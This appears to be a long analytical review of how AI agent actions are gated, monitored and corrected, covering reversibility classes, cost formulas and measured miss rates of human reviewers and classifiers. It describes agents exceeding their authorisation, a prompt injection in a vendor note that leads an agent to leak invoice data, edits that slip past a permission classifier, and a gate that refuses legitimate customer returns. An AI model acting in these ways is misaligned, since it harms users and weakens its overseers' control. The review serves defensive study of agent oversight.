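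Their argument is about human speakers, and some of it doesn't apply to a bot. If a filter wrongly blocks one of Grok's replies, it harms the user who asked and other readers, who can usually look elsewhere or post their own views, but it doesn't silence a dissenter. Wrongly blocking a bot is therefore less serious than wrongly blocking a person, which strengthens the case for prevention. Punishment can't deter the bot itself, though public condemnation can put pressure on xAI.

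The arguments about audiences and rule-makers still apply when the speaker is an AI. Whether a sentence is hateful depends on its context, even if a machine wrote it, and a filter that blocked every mention of Hitler would also block history lessons. Chiao and Harel want norms to be able to adapt because this benefits society, and that benefit doesn't depend on the speaker having a right to speak. They also warn that strong advance controls let company executives shape norms about politics and sex. A company that filters a popular chatbot has a similar power, and outsiders can't easily see what it blocks.

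Grok's posts praising Hitler were public, so users and campaigners could complain about them. If a filter had blocked them, perhaps only xAI would have known what its model was producing. But the company could allow much of the same scrutiny by publishing records of what it blocks, without first exposing the targets to the posts. The free-speech argument therefore supports openness about what a filter blocks more than it supports letting a bot post unchecked. It hardly applies to payments or deleted files.

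### Noticing the harm and being able to undo it

Critics object that correction works only if someone notices the harm in time and can reverse it. Patil and colleagues acknowledge that feedback on an agent's work may come only after other work depends on the mistake. If an agent enters a wrong price on Monday and the company notices on Friday, restoring the records from Monday would also erase four days of correct entries.

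According to *Can You Undo It?* (2026), an operator needs more than an undo command to justify letting an agent act alone. The operator also needs a record of the earlier state, the authority to restore it, a recovery path that someone has verified, and protection for work done after the action, and the action must have no irreversible effects outside the system. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends describing undo by its consequences, since restoring a file on one computer doesn't withdraw a version already released to the public. Agents can also be poor at recovery. In *UndoBench*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) found that two small models completed 84% of tasks under normal conditions but recovered only 47% of the time when a fault occurred in a task they could otherwise do.

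Defenders of correction can reply that gates also depend on detecting errors, and must do so before there is a result to inspect. Software can also inspect results faster than people can. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Approved Actions* that an approved database update may also leave behind a notification that nobody approved. Their program compares the lasting changes with the approved ones before the agent continues. On 206 business tasks, it stopped every incorrect result they tested from becoming final, but it works only in systems where it can collect the changes and hold them back.

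Some actions can't be undone, so supporters of this approach say operators should prepare and test recovery before they deploy an agent, and withhold any power whose effects they can't reverse or limit. This works well for a coding agent that edits a copy of a project and has no access to live systems. It helps much less with an agent whose job is to pay suppliers or answer the public, because the agent couldn't do that job without such powers.

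## The case for choosing by action, according to what can be undone

Even an agent that pays suppliers spends most of its time on work that nobody needs to check in advance, such as reading invoices, filing them and drafting emails. Sending the money and sending the emails may be the only steps the company can't undo. The third position is to hold actions like these until they have been checked, let the agent do everything else without advance checks, and correct its mistakes afterwards.

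People who start from either of the other positions often arrive at one similar to this. For example, Fokou's gated design keeps copies for rollback, and GoEx withholds credentials where it can't undo the result. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* applies this compromise in three tiers. Agents take low-risk, reversible actions on their own, notify an operator as they take medium-risk ones, and wait for approval before taking high-risk or irreversible ones.

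Reviewing only irreversible actions would take little time if they were rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify about a million tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) from customers' systems, and only 0.8% seemed irreversible. A reviewer who received only those would get one request per 125 calls, and might have time to read it. But Claude judged each call in isolation, and nearly half came from software engineering, where much of the work is easy to undo. The share of irreversible calls could be far higher for an agent that deals with customers all day.

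*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested a gate of this kind, which held back deletions, rollbacks and similar changes until the agent cited new, checkable evidence or the user confirmed a second time. In each run, the agent had correct, verified work and then received a message falsely blaming that work for a later problem. In one task, a manager blamed a website's security certificate, and removing it would have cut off secure access to the site. Two models damaged the good work in 42% of runs without the gate and 12% with it.

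The harmful actions in this test were attempted corrections, so an operator who lets an agent repair its own mistakes may need a gate on the repairs too. The test can't measure how often such a gate would obstruct necessary repairs, because every accusation was false. A written instruction to find evidence first, with no gate to enforce it, also reduced the damage to 13%.

### Four classes of action

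*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts actions by what it takes to undo them. The paper is about users who change their minds halfway through a task, but the same distinctions apply when someone discovers that an action was harmful.

| Class | What undoing it takes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | Nothing, because the action changed nothing | Reading a file |
| Reversible | An action that restores the earlier state exactly | Creating a file, then deleting it |
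| Compensable | An action that leaves things acceptable, at a cost | Booking a ticket, then cancelling it for a fee |
| Irreversible | No remedy exists, or only a prohibitively expensive one | Deleting the only copy of some data |

Programmers normally call an action idempotent if running it twice has the same effect as running it once. Zhai and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for actions that leave the outside world unchanged. They acknowledge that the scheme mirrors the saga pattern.

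Once an agent has taken a compensable action that conflicts with what the user wants, even a perfect planner can't avoid the expense or effort of compensating for it. After a conflicting irreversible action, the agent can't fully satisfy the user at all. Both conclusions follow almost directly from the definitions, but they mean that operators can reduce these losses only by changing the tools or the order of the work, for example by adding a cancellation function or leaving irreversible steps until last. If an agent prepares thirty payments before sending any, the bookkeeper can check them in one batch and has more time to notice a false invoice.

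The classes also help software decide how much work to undo. Zhai and colleagues built a program that looks for the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the user's new instruction. It returns to the point just before that action, compensates for it where possible, and replans the rest. In one run, an agent had already sent a proposal for an indoor dinner when the user asked for an outdoor barbecue. The program kept eight earlier steps, compensated for the proposal and continued.

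In 144 runs, this method discarded an average of 0.8 completed steps, while undoing everything and starting again discarded 11.4. An AI judge scored the results about equally, at 3.1 and 3.2 out of 5. However, the tools were simulated and the researchers had labelled each one with its class beforehand, whereas someone running a real agent has to work out the labels first.

### Five levels for real tools

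In *Can You Undo It?* (November 2026), Waghmare and Sufi attempt that labelling for real tools, using five classes and suggesting a policy for each.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Act freely | Viewing changes to code |
| R1, restorable | Putting back a complete record of the earlier state, before any outsider has seen or acted on the change | Act, then notify | Committing code (saving it to a project's history) |
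| R2, compensable | A known further action at a limited cost | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget | Creating a database table |
| R3, hard to recover | Help from a person or an outside process, or effort with no clear limit | Ask each time | Closing a browser tab |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall the result or make up for it | Never act without approval | Running a command that changes database records |

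Before a call runs, their software looks up the tool in a registry and applies any rules about the call's arguments, the details the agent fills in. A request to preview a file edit can therefore get a lower class than the edit itself. The software treats an unknown tool as R4. By default, it asks for approval before running R2 to R4 calls and leaves R0 and R1 to whatever rules the agent's own program applies.

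An operator can lower some actions to R1 by saving the earlier state first. If the save fails, the action returns to its original class. This doesn't work for disclosures, because people who have read the information still know it after the earlier state is restored.

A further rule, the session guard, covers leaks in which an agent reads data and later sends it out, for example in a web request. Once an agent has read data, the guard raises to R4 any call that could send data out, unless every destination is on an approved list.

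The registry covers 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Waghmare and Sufi label 333 tools R0, meaning they change nothing, and 115 R4, meaning their effects are irreversible. By these labels, more than half of the 203 tools that can change something are irreversible. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's 0.8%, which is a share of calls, because agents use some tools far more often than others.

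Tool developers can already supply hints about whether a tool only reads data or can destroy it. Waghmare and Sufi could compare these hints with the registry for 481 tools, and 118 were classified differently. Thirteen of those differences arise because the hints cannot mark an action as compensable.

#### The test on recorded attacks

Waghmare and Sufi tested the guard on 2,158 recorded runs of one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from two public benchmarks. They worked out where each policy would have paused for approval, without rerunning the agent. A prompt injection was present in 949 of the runs. The attacker achieved their goal in 47 of these, and the researchers could identify the action responsible for 29 of those 47.

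| Policy | Attack actions held for approval, of 29 | Approval requests in 1,209 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only before high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask before anything that writes or changes data | 18 | 1,895 |
| Session guard | 29 | 1,904 |

The guard covered 11 more attack actions than the simple read/write rule and made only nine more requests. It covered those 11 only because it treated web requests as a possible route for leaks. When Waghmare and Sufi treated web requests as ordinary reading, the guard held 18 of the 29 actions, the same number as the read/write rule. The result is therefore good evidence for watching where data can leave, but it gives little reason to prefer five classes to two.

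Holding an action for approval also doesn't stop it, since the reviewer may approve it. In the harmless runs, the guard would have requested approval for about one in five calls. Of the 770 harmless runs in which the agent had originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a request. More than nine-tenths of the harmless runs were customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop or a phone company, where the work often ends in a change to someone's account. In jobs like these, requiring approval for every action at R2 or above may give reviewers a longer list than supporters hope for.

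#### How reliable the labels are

The labels are uncertain. Waghmare and Sufi drafted them with AI help, and Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148. Only 75 of the ratings matched the draft; 67 were higher and six were lower. The sample included all 31 tools in R1, the class in which an agent may make changes and report them afterwards. Only one of these tools kept its label, and the other 30 moved to classes that require approval.

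Sufi is a coauthor and approved 139 of the AI-suggested ratings in batches, so the comparison doesn't measure agreement between independent raters, which remains unknown. Some of the differences came from unsettled questions, such as whether a change still counts as restorable if it sends someone a notification. An organisation that adopted the scheme would have to answer these questions before it knew which actions its agents could take unchecked.

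### A rule for comparing costs

Whether a gate is worthwhile depends on the size of the loss and the quality of the gate as well as on reversibility. A simple formula can combine these factors. The values below describe an invented agent.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that an action is harmful | 0.001 |
| L | Loss from a harmful action if nobody corrects it | $10,000 |
| m | Miss rate of the gate | 0.17 |
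| f | False-block rate of the gate | 0.004 |
| c | Cost of one false block | $1 |
| w | Cost of checking one action | $0.01 |
| s | Cost of monitoring one action | $0.005 |
| d | Chance that monitoring detects a harmful action | 0.95 |
| r | Share of the loss that correction recovers | 0.99 or 0.1 |
| k | Cost of one repair | $20 |

The two error rates come from Anthropic's own tests of auto mode, and the miss rate is based on only 52 examples. The other values are assumptions.

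With a gate alone, the operator pays w for every action. A share 1 − p of actions are harmless, and the gate blocks a fraction f of those at a cost of c each. A share p are harmful, and the gate misses a fraction m of those, each of which costs the full loss L. The average cost per action is

gate only = w + (1 − p)fc + pmL

With correction alone, the operator pays s to monitor every action. If monitoring detects a harmful action, the operator recovers rL and pays k for the repair. On average, a harmful action then costs L(1 − dr) + dk, so

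correction only = s + p[L(1 − dr) + dk]

With both, the operator pays for checking and monitoring, but needs to correct only the harmful actions that the gate misses:

both = w + (1 − p)fc + s + pm[L(1 − dr) + dk]

Suppose that the operator can recover 99% of the loss once someone detects the problem. A harmful action then costs 10,000 × (1 − 0.95 × 0.99) + 0.95 × 20, or $614 on average, under correction alone. If only 10% is recoverable, the figure is $9,069. Harmful actions make up one in a thousand, which gives these costs per action:

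| Approach | 99% recoverable | 10% recoverable |
|---|---|---|
| Gate only | $1.71 | $1.71 |
| Correction only | $0.62 | $9.07 |
| Both | $0.12 | $1.56 |

An operator who can use only one approach should choose it according to how much can be undone, as the third position recommends. With these values, correction alone is cheaper than the gate alone if more than about 87% of the loss can be recovered.

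Using both is cheapest in either column, however. When an automated check costs a cent and a mistake can cost $10,000, it makes sense to check even actions whose effects are almost completely recoverable. Adding a gate to correction pays for itself if

w + (1 − p)fc < p(1 − m)[L(1 − dr) + dk]

In this example, adding blocking to correction is worthwhile when a harmful action would still cost more than about $17 on average after correction, including the cost of the repair. An unwanted edit to a draft could cost less than that. If the edit would cause a $50 loss, 99% of it recoverable, and take $5 to repair, the average cost after correction is under $8. Correction alone then costs about 1.3 cents per action, compared with 2 cents for using both. The amount of harm that would remain after correction is therefore a better test than reversibility alone.

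#### An inattentive reviewer

The comparison changes when the gate is a human reviewer. In Anthropic's controlled test, reviewers missed 86.4% of the dangerous commands. If m is 0.864 and each review costs $1, the gate alone costs $9.64 per action, which is more than correction alone costs even when only a tenth of the loss is recoverable.

Adding this reviewer to correction lowers the cost slightly when 10% is recoverable, from $9.07 to $8.84. When 99% is recoverable, it raises the cost from $0.62 to $1.54, because the operator pays $1 per review to someone who approves almost everything. Such a reviewer is worth adding only for actions that would still cost at least about $7,400 on average after correction.

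The case for choosing by action is therefore strongest for human approval, because reviewers are expensive and easily become less careful when they get many requests. If fewer requests made them more careful, the benefit could be large. A reviewer who still cost a dollar but missed only 17% would reduce the cost of the gate alone to $2.70.

#### What the rule assumes

The most important assumption is that the two layers fail independently. The formula for using both assumes that monitoring is equally likely to detect a harmful action whether or not the gate missed it. But an action that gets past the gate may also get past the monitor, especially if the same model does both jobs. If a classifier misinterprets what the user has authorised, a monitor built on the same model may later make the same mistake.

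In the worst case, the 5% of harmful actions that monitoring fails to detect would all be among the 17% that the gate misses. Monitoring would then detect only 12 of every 17 harmful actions that the gate misses. With 99% of the loss recoverable, the cost of using both would rise from $0.12 to $0.53, not far below the $0.62 for correction alone.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, describe a similar problem across many organisations. They argue that a single fault can affect all the agents that depend on one model, however many there are. They also prove that detection and reversal can't replace prevention against irreversible harm, but they assume that review can't intercept the irreversible action, which is close to assuming the conclusion. Their case corresponds to r = 0 in the cost rule, where monitoring recovers nothing from the action it detects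 and can help only by alerting someone in time to stop the next one. The rule leaves out that benefit because it treats every action separately.

The rule also compares averages, but an average loss of $10,000 could come from many similar mistakes or from a few that would bankrupt the company. A company at risk of ruin has reason to pay for more protection than the formula justifies. Harm to strangers counts only if the operator includes it in L. The rule treats r, the recoverable share, as fixed, although it often shrinks while a problem goes unnoticed.

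Finally, r has to measure how much of the harm can be undone, which can differ greatly from what software can restore. X could delete Grok's posts praising Hitler, but deleting them did little for people who had already read them.

### The same call can be reversible or not

Critics of reversibility classes point out that a tool's name is a poor guide to whether a particular use of it can be undone. A `git push`, which uploads code to a server, is routine if the server is private but may be a leak if it is public. Anthropic's classifier now checks the destination before deciding. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) describes a design for agents that manage computing clusters, in which an agent can change a development system without asking but needs approval to change the live one. Deletions need approval even on the development system, and the software blocks them on the live one.

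Whether an action can be undone can depend on the circumstances, even when the arguments are identical. Waghmare and Sufi found this when they tested some of their own labels. They had classed committing code as restorable, and the documented undo usually worked. But when the agent committed in the middle of a merge, which combines two lines of work, the undo restored the files but lost the record that a merge was in progress. After a browser tab was closed, Chromium and Firefox could bring back text typed into a plain form, but Safari couldn't. None of the three recovered an unsaved draft from a richer text editor.

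Waghmare and Sufi also tested what an undo does to later work. In one case, someone added a row to a database table that the agent had created. Deleting the table returned the database to exactly its earlier state, but also deleted the new row. A guard that checked for later changes blocked the deletion, which kept the row but left the agent's table for someone to deal with.

Defenders can answer with more detailed rules that depend on an action's arguments, its destination and the current state of the system. Someone has to write those rules and update them as the tools change. Waghmare and Sufi's software passed all 738 checks of its rules, but they derived the expected answers from the same rules, so a mistaken rule would have passed too.

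### Reversible steps can add up to an irreversible result

Suppose a company keeps its customer records on one server and a backup on another. The registry lists deleting either copy as reversible, because the company can restore it from the other. An agent deletes the backup to save space, and later deletes the original to tidy up. Each label was correct when someone wrote it, but the two deletions together permanently erased the records.

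Software could catch the second deletion if it checked again whether the backup still existed. Risk levels set once for each tool would miss it. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) proposes such levels and acknowledges that they don't cover tools that are harmless alone but dangerous in combination. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) reserves the top level of its severity scale for sequences of increasingly serious actions, such as copying data out and then deleting it.

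Repetition causes a similar problem. An agent that issues 120 mistaken refunds of $40 loses as much as the fraudulent $4,800 transfer, though each refund might be too small to need approval. A $500 daily limit on refunds made without approval would stop the agent after twelve. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* similarly limits spending and the number of changes an agent can make in a given period. Such limits restrict the damage without anyone having to foresee the sequence of actions, but they also interrupt the agent on a busy day when every refund is correct.

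Some actions matter mainly because of what they make possible next. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) sorts a bank agent's possible actions into twelve classes, mainly by reversibility. It treats drafts as fully reversible and wire transfers as irreversible. But it ranks changes to permissions and the creation of further agents above wire transfers, because they expand what the agent can do. An administrator may be able to revoke a permission in seconds, but that won't undo what the agent has already done with it.

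### Irreversible actions are often what the user wants

A gate that treats irreversibility as a reason to refuse will block a lot of legitimate work. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, built one that looks for a way to undo each change before allowing it. A person first lists which actions undo which others, and how completely. The software uses this list to assemble a sequence of undo steps and gives the sequence the score of its lowest-scoring step. It refuses the change if that score is below 0.8 out of 1 or if it finds no complete sequence.

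They tested the gate with six models on simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a phone company. Average task scores rose in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. Four of the weaker models gained 0.11 to 0.18 points out of 1 on airline tasks. In the shop, the score of one stronger model, gpt-oss-120B, fell from 0.46 to 0.21. The gate blocked 150 of that model's attempts to process returns and 103 of its attempts to process exchanges, which customers may have asked for.

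Even the airline gains may have had little to do with reversibility. When Kang and colleagues removed most of the undo list, so that the gate refused almost every change, one of the models gained about as much as it did with the full list. A weak agent may score better when it does less. The scores also measure completed tasks, so they can't show how much harm the gate prevented.

Auto mode's rule that a specific request can lift a block would avoid many of these refusals. If a customer asked to return a particular pair of shoes, that request would authorise the return, and the gate would only need to check that the agent was returning the right pair.

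## How often people and classifiers stop dangerous actions

Even a gate that only confirms the agent is returning the right shoes depends on its reviewer to recognise a mistake. The cost rule used miss rates of 86.4% for human reviewers and 17% for a classifier. Both figures come from Anthropic, which sells the classifier, and other researchers have measured very different rates. Much of the variation comes from which actions they tested and how much the reviewer knew about what the user wanted.

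### People approving one command at a time

The figure for people comes from a study Anthropic published in August 2026. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Approving the prompt would not have run anything dangerous.

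The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases (13.6%). Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in a table:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| All | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The classifier missed 116 commands, and requiring a person's approval as well would have stopped only six of them. If people had caught these commands at their overall rate, they would have stopped about 16. People and the classifier therefore tended to miss the same commands, so multiplying their miss rates would overstate the protection from using both.

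The testers had none of their own code at stake, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do much damage. Developers have more reason to read a command that could delete their own work. Anthropic was also testing its own product, shortly before making it the default. The study compared the two reviewers only on dangerous commands, so a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. For these reasons, 13.6% is a weak estimate of how often developers stop dangerous commands in their own projects. But the gap between people and the classifier is so large that these problems probably don't explain all of it.

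### Fatigue is only part of the explanation

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue could explain the drop, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been less careful from the start.

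Fatigue also can't explain why about five in six testers approved the command early on. Part of the reason may be that dangerous prompts are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) describes the prevalence effect, in which people looking for something uncommon, such as abnormal blood cells, answer "no" more often and so miss more real cases. The effect is well documented in visual search and would plausibly affect someone who has approved hundreds of harmless commands, but Anthropic's study didn't test for it.

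Developers describe similar habits. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they had become less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped review under time pressure. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents about seven types of action, including running destructive commands and reading files that contain secrets. Of these developers, 64% said they often approved at least one type without close review.

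Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote were about as likely as others to often approve some type of action without close review (61% against 67%, a gap that could easily be chance). Developers who knew of security or privacy problems involving agents were more likely to do so than those who knew of none (70% against 43%). This difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more actions. These self-reports don't show how many of the approved actions were harmful, but they suggest that warning developers about the risks won't be enough to make them read the approval prompts.

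Many users also remove the prompts. According to Anthropic, by June 2026 about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules covered every Python command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. OpenAI found similar rules among its own staff, including one that always allowed the agent to start a second copy of itself with no approvals required.

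*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that a failure of user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to run without asking. In 31, the prompt told the user too little, and some reports involved both problems. Because the reports cover only failures, they can't show how often approval works. They do show that measuring how often users miss dangerous actions when prompted leaves out the actions that ran without a prompt.

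### What the reviewer is asked to judge

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans. Part of the reason may be that a plan describes what the agent intends to achieve, which the user usually has an opinion about, while a permission prompt often shows a line of code. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in products show only the raw command, while plans and previews of file changes give the reviewer much more information. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets whatever code is in the file run.

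In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) changed only what the prompt showed to test whether a better question helps. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to the auditor. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so a reviewer who sees only the request has no reason to refuse.

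Eighty volunteers, 20 for each version of the prompt, made 12 decisions each. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions.

| What the prompt showed | Miss rate | False-block rate | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 s |
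| The same facts, organised around the combined consequence | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33.2 s |

In the invoice scenario, the last version stated that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The reviewer still had to compare this with the instruction to send totals only.

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organising it added a further 8.3 percentage points, which could be chance in a study of this size. Reviewers with more information also refused more harmless requests. Miss rates would probably be higher in ordinary use, where far fewer than half of requests are harmful and people have less reason to be suspicious. A summary of consequences also depends on software that can work them out, and the monitor Hossain and colleagues built for this missed about 11% of violations in a separate test.

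People may supervise better when they can understand an action's consequences without technical knowledge. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who decided whether to approve each action separately, from plain-language descriptions, stopped about 60% of these seven and also refused about 6% of the actions the task required.

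That is far better than 13.6%, but the tests differ in almost every respect. Yan's sessions were short, more than a third of the actions were overreach, and some of that overreach was mild. Only 12% of participants refused to let the AI call the airport to confirm the flight, while 79% refused to let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Some participants may have welcomed the extra help.

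In a second group, a model approved eight harmless actions and sent the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went too far. This group stopped only 54% of the overreaching actions, although fewer prompts might be expected to make people more careful. A short session may not tire people enough for the reduction to matter. A third group set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules and, when prompted, approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions. Overall, this group stopped about 40% of the overreaching actions.

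*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) reached a related conclusion in a simulation that assumed each prompt makes the next approval more likely. Fewer prompts helped only when the remaining ones covered the dangerous actions. This follows from how the simulation works and isn't evidence about real people, but it does show that designers who reduce the number of prompts have to keep the ones for those actions.

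People who judge finished work can also miss what they aren't looking for. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced defects. Participants readily noticed defects that made the checks fail, but often missed defects in code that passed the checks, while feeling highly confident. Patil and colleagues' argument that results are easier to judge than proposals therefore holds best when problems in the result are easy to see.

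### The classifier's two stages

In March 2026, Anthropic published error rates for auto mode, measured on three sets of actions. The first was 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, which it used to measure false blocks. The second was 52 real "overeager" actions, in which Claude had tried to help but gone beyond what the user authorised. The third was 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

| | False blocks, 10,000 real calls | Misses, 52 overeager actions | Misses, 1,000 synthetic leaks |
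|---|---|---|---|
| Fast first stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage cuts false blocks by about 95%, but misses more than double in both tests. To see what that means in practice, suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions and 100 of them are dangerous:

| | Dangerous actions caught | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
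| Fast first stage alone | 93 | 7 | About 8,500 |
| Both stages | 83 | 17 | About 400 |

More than four-fifths of the full gate's 483 blocks are mistakes. If users learn that most blocks are wrong, they may start overriding them out of habit, which is another form of approval fatigue. False blocks also add up over a long session. If each harmless action has an independent 0.4% chance of being blocked, an agent that takes 100 of them has about a one-in-three chance of at least one false block.

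The second stage avoids roughly 800 false blocks for each extra dangerous action it lets through. If a false block costs $1, as in the earlier example, the second stage is worth using only if the average missed action costs less than about $800 after any correction. By this estimate, the first stage alone would be better for an agent that can lose $10,000 at a time. But a gate that stopped one harmless action in twelve would interrupt work so often that its users might turn it off.

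#### What 52 cases can show

A miss rate of 17% on 52 actions means about nine misses. With so few cases, a slightly different sample could easily have given a different rate. A standard way to calculate the range, the Wilson interval, uses the observed rate p, the number of cases n, and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence:

range = [p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 9/52 and n = 52, this gives roughly 9% to 30%. Across this range, the gate alone would cost about $0.91 to $3.01 per action, compared with $1.71 in the invented example from the previous section. Correction alone would still be cheaper than the gate when 99% of the loss is recoverable, and still more expensive when only 10% is.

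The interval accounts only for chance, not for bias in how Anthropic found the cases, which came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later. The set therefore excludes harmful actions that nobody noticed, and those might be harder for a classifier to catch too. The leak test is large enough to give a much narrower range, about 4% to 7%, but it used generated examples of only one kind of harm.

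In March, Anthropic described auto mode as "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. The August study compared the classifier with typical testers, most of whom were not careful, so its results don't contradict that description.

#### A similar gate from OpenAI

OpenAI has measured its own equivalent for Codex, its coding agent. Codex works in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can edit project files but can't reach the network. A second model approves or refuses its requests to act outside the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the workload with 10,000 Codex actions at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewing model, which refused seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped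 to ask the user after the other three.

The reviewing model approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved, which implies a false-block rate of 0.9%. The rate falls to 0.07% when measured against all the agent's actions, including those that never needed review. False-block rates for two products are comparable only if both use the same denominator. Users' decisions are also an unreliable standard because people approve nearly everything, so some of the model's refusals may have been right.

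The model missed 9.7% of synthetic overeager actions, and Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of real ones. These rates can't be compared directly because the two companies used different cases. Both companies were also testing their own products.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic tried to measure whether a gate reduces harm in everyday use, which tests with chosen actions can't show. It used Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to let the company analyse their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm meant harm at least as severe as deleting rows from a live database. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those under manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

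These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose the safety systems flag 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions. In 10,000 sessions of each kind, they would flag 100 manual sessions, about six seriously harmful, and 300 auto mode sessions, about seven seriously harmful. Auto mode would then have slightly more seriously harmful sessions, despite its lower percentage. If the systems flag both kinds equally often, auto mode has fewer. Anthropic doesn't report the flagging rates.

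Users also chose their own mode. People who kept manual approval may have worked on riskier systems, or had broad rules that let most commands through without a prompt. The comparison is consistent with the tester study, but it can't show that changing modes would have prevented the harm.

### Why an outside test found an 81% miss rate

The first independent test of auto mode, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), produced a much worse result. The researchers wrote 128 requests that left some doubt about what the agent was allowed to change. The agent had to cancel computing jobs, restart services, or delete old files or branches, while leaving similar ones alone. The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something. Of the 142 that would affect a forbidden target, auto mode allowed 115, a miss rate of 81%.

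Some of the misses were edits to project files, which mostly bypass the classifier. In this test, some of those files controlled the jobs and stored objects, and the agent often edited them when the usual command wasn't available. These edits accounted for 93 of the 253 actions and 51 of the 115 misses. For a user, those misses are still failures of the gate. But among the actions it did review, the classifier blocked 32% of the permitted ones and missed 70% of the forbidden ones, so the unreviewed edits explain only a small part of the gap with Anthropic's 17% miss rate.

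The choice of cases explains more of the difference between the two rates. Anthropic's 52 actions had struck someone as wrong, whereas Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets close together. For example, a command to delete one old branch looks the same whether the branch belongs to the user or to a colleague. Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their rate directly with Anthropic's.

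The classifier also often lacked the rule it needed. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested newer versions of Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on the same 128 requests in November. Their permission checks missed 54%, 93% and 80% of the forbidden actions, respectively. But 132 of the 143 forbidden actions broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had looked up. For example, one user asked the agent to delete old files from certain tickets. The answer key allowed the agent to delete only the user's own files, but the request didn't mention that limit.

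Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request specifying which owner, environment and part of the project the agent was allowed to touch, and tested each gate on the same actions again.

| Gate | Forbidden actions | Miss rate, original request | Miss rate, limits stated | False-block rate, original request | False-block rate, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 24 | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
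| Codex | 84 | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 35 | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

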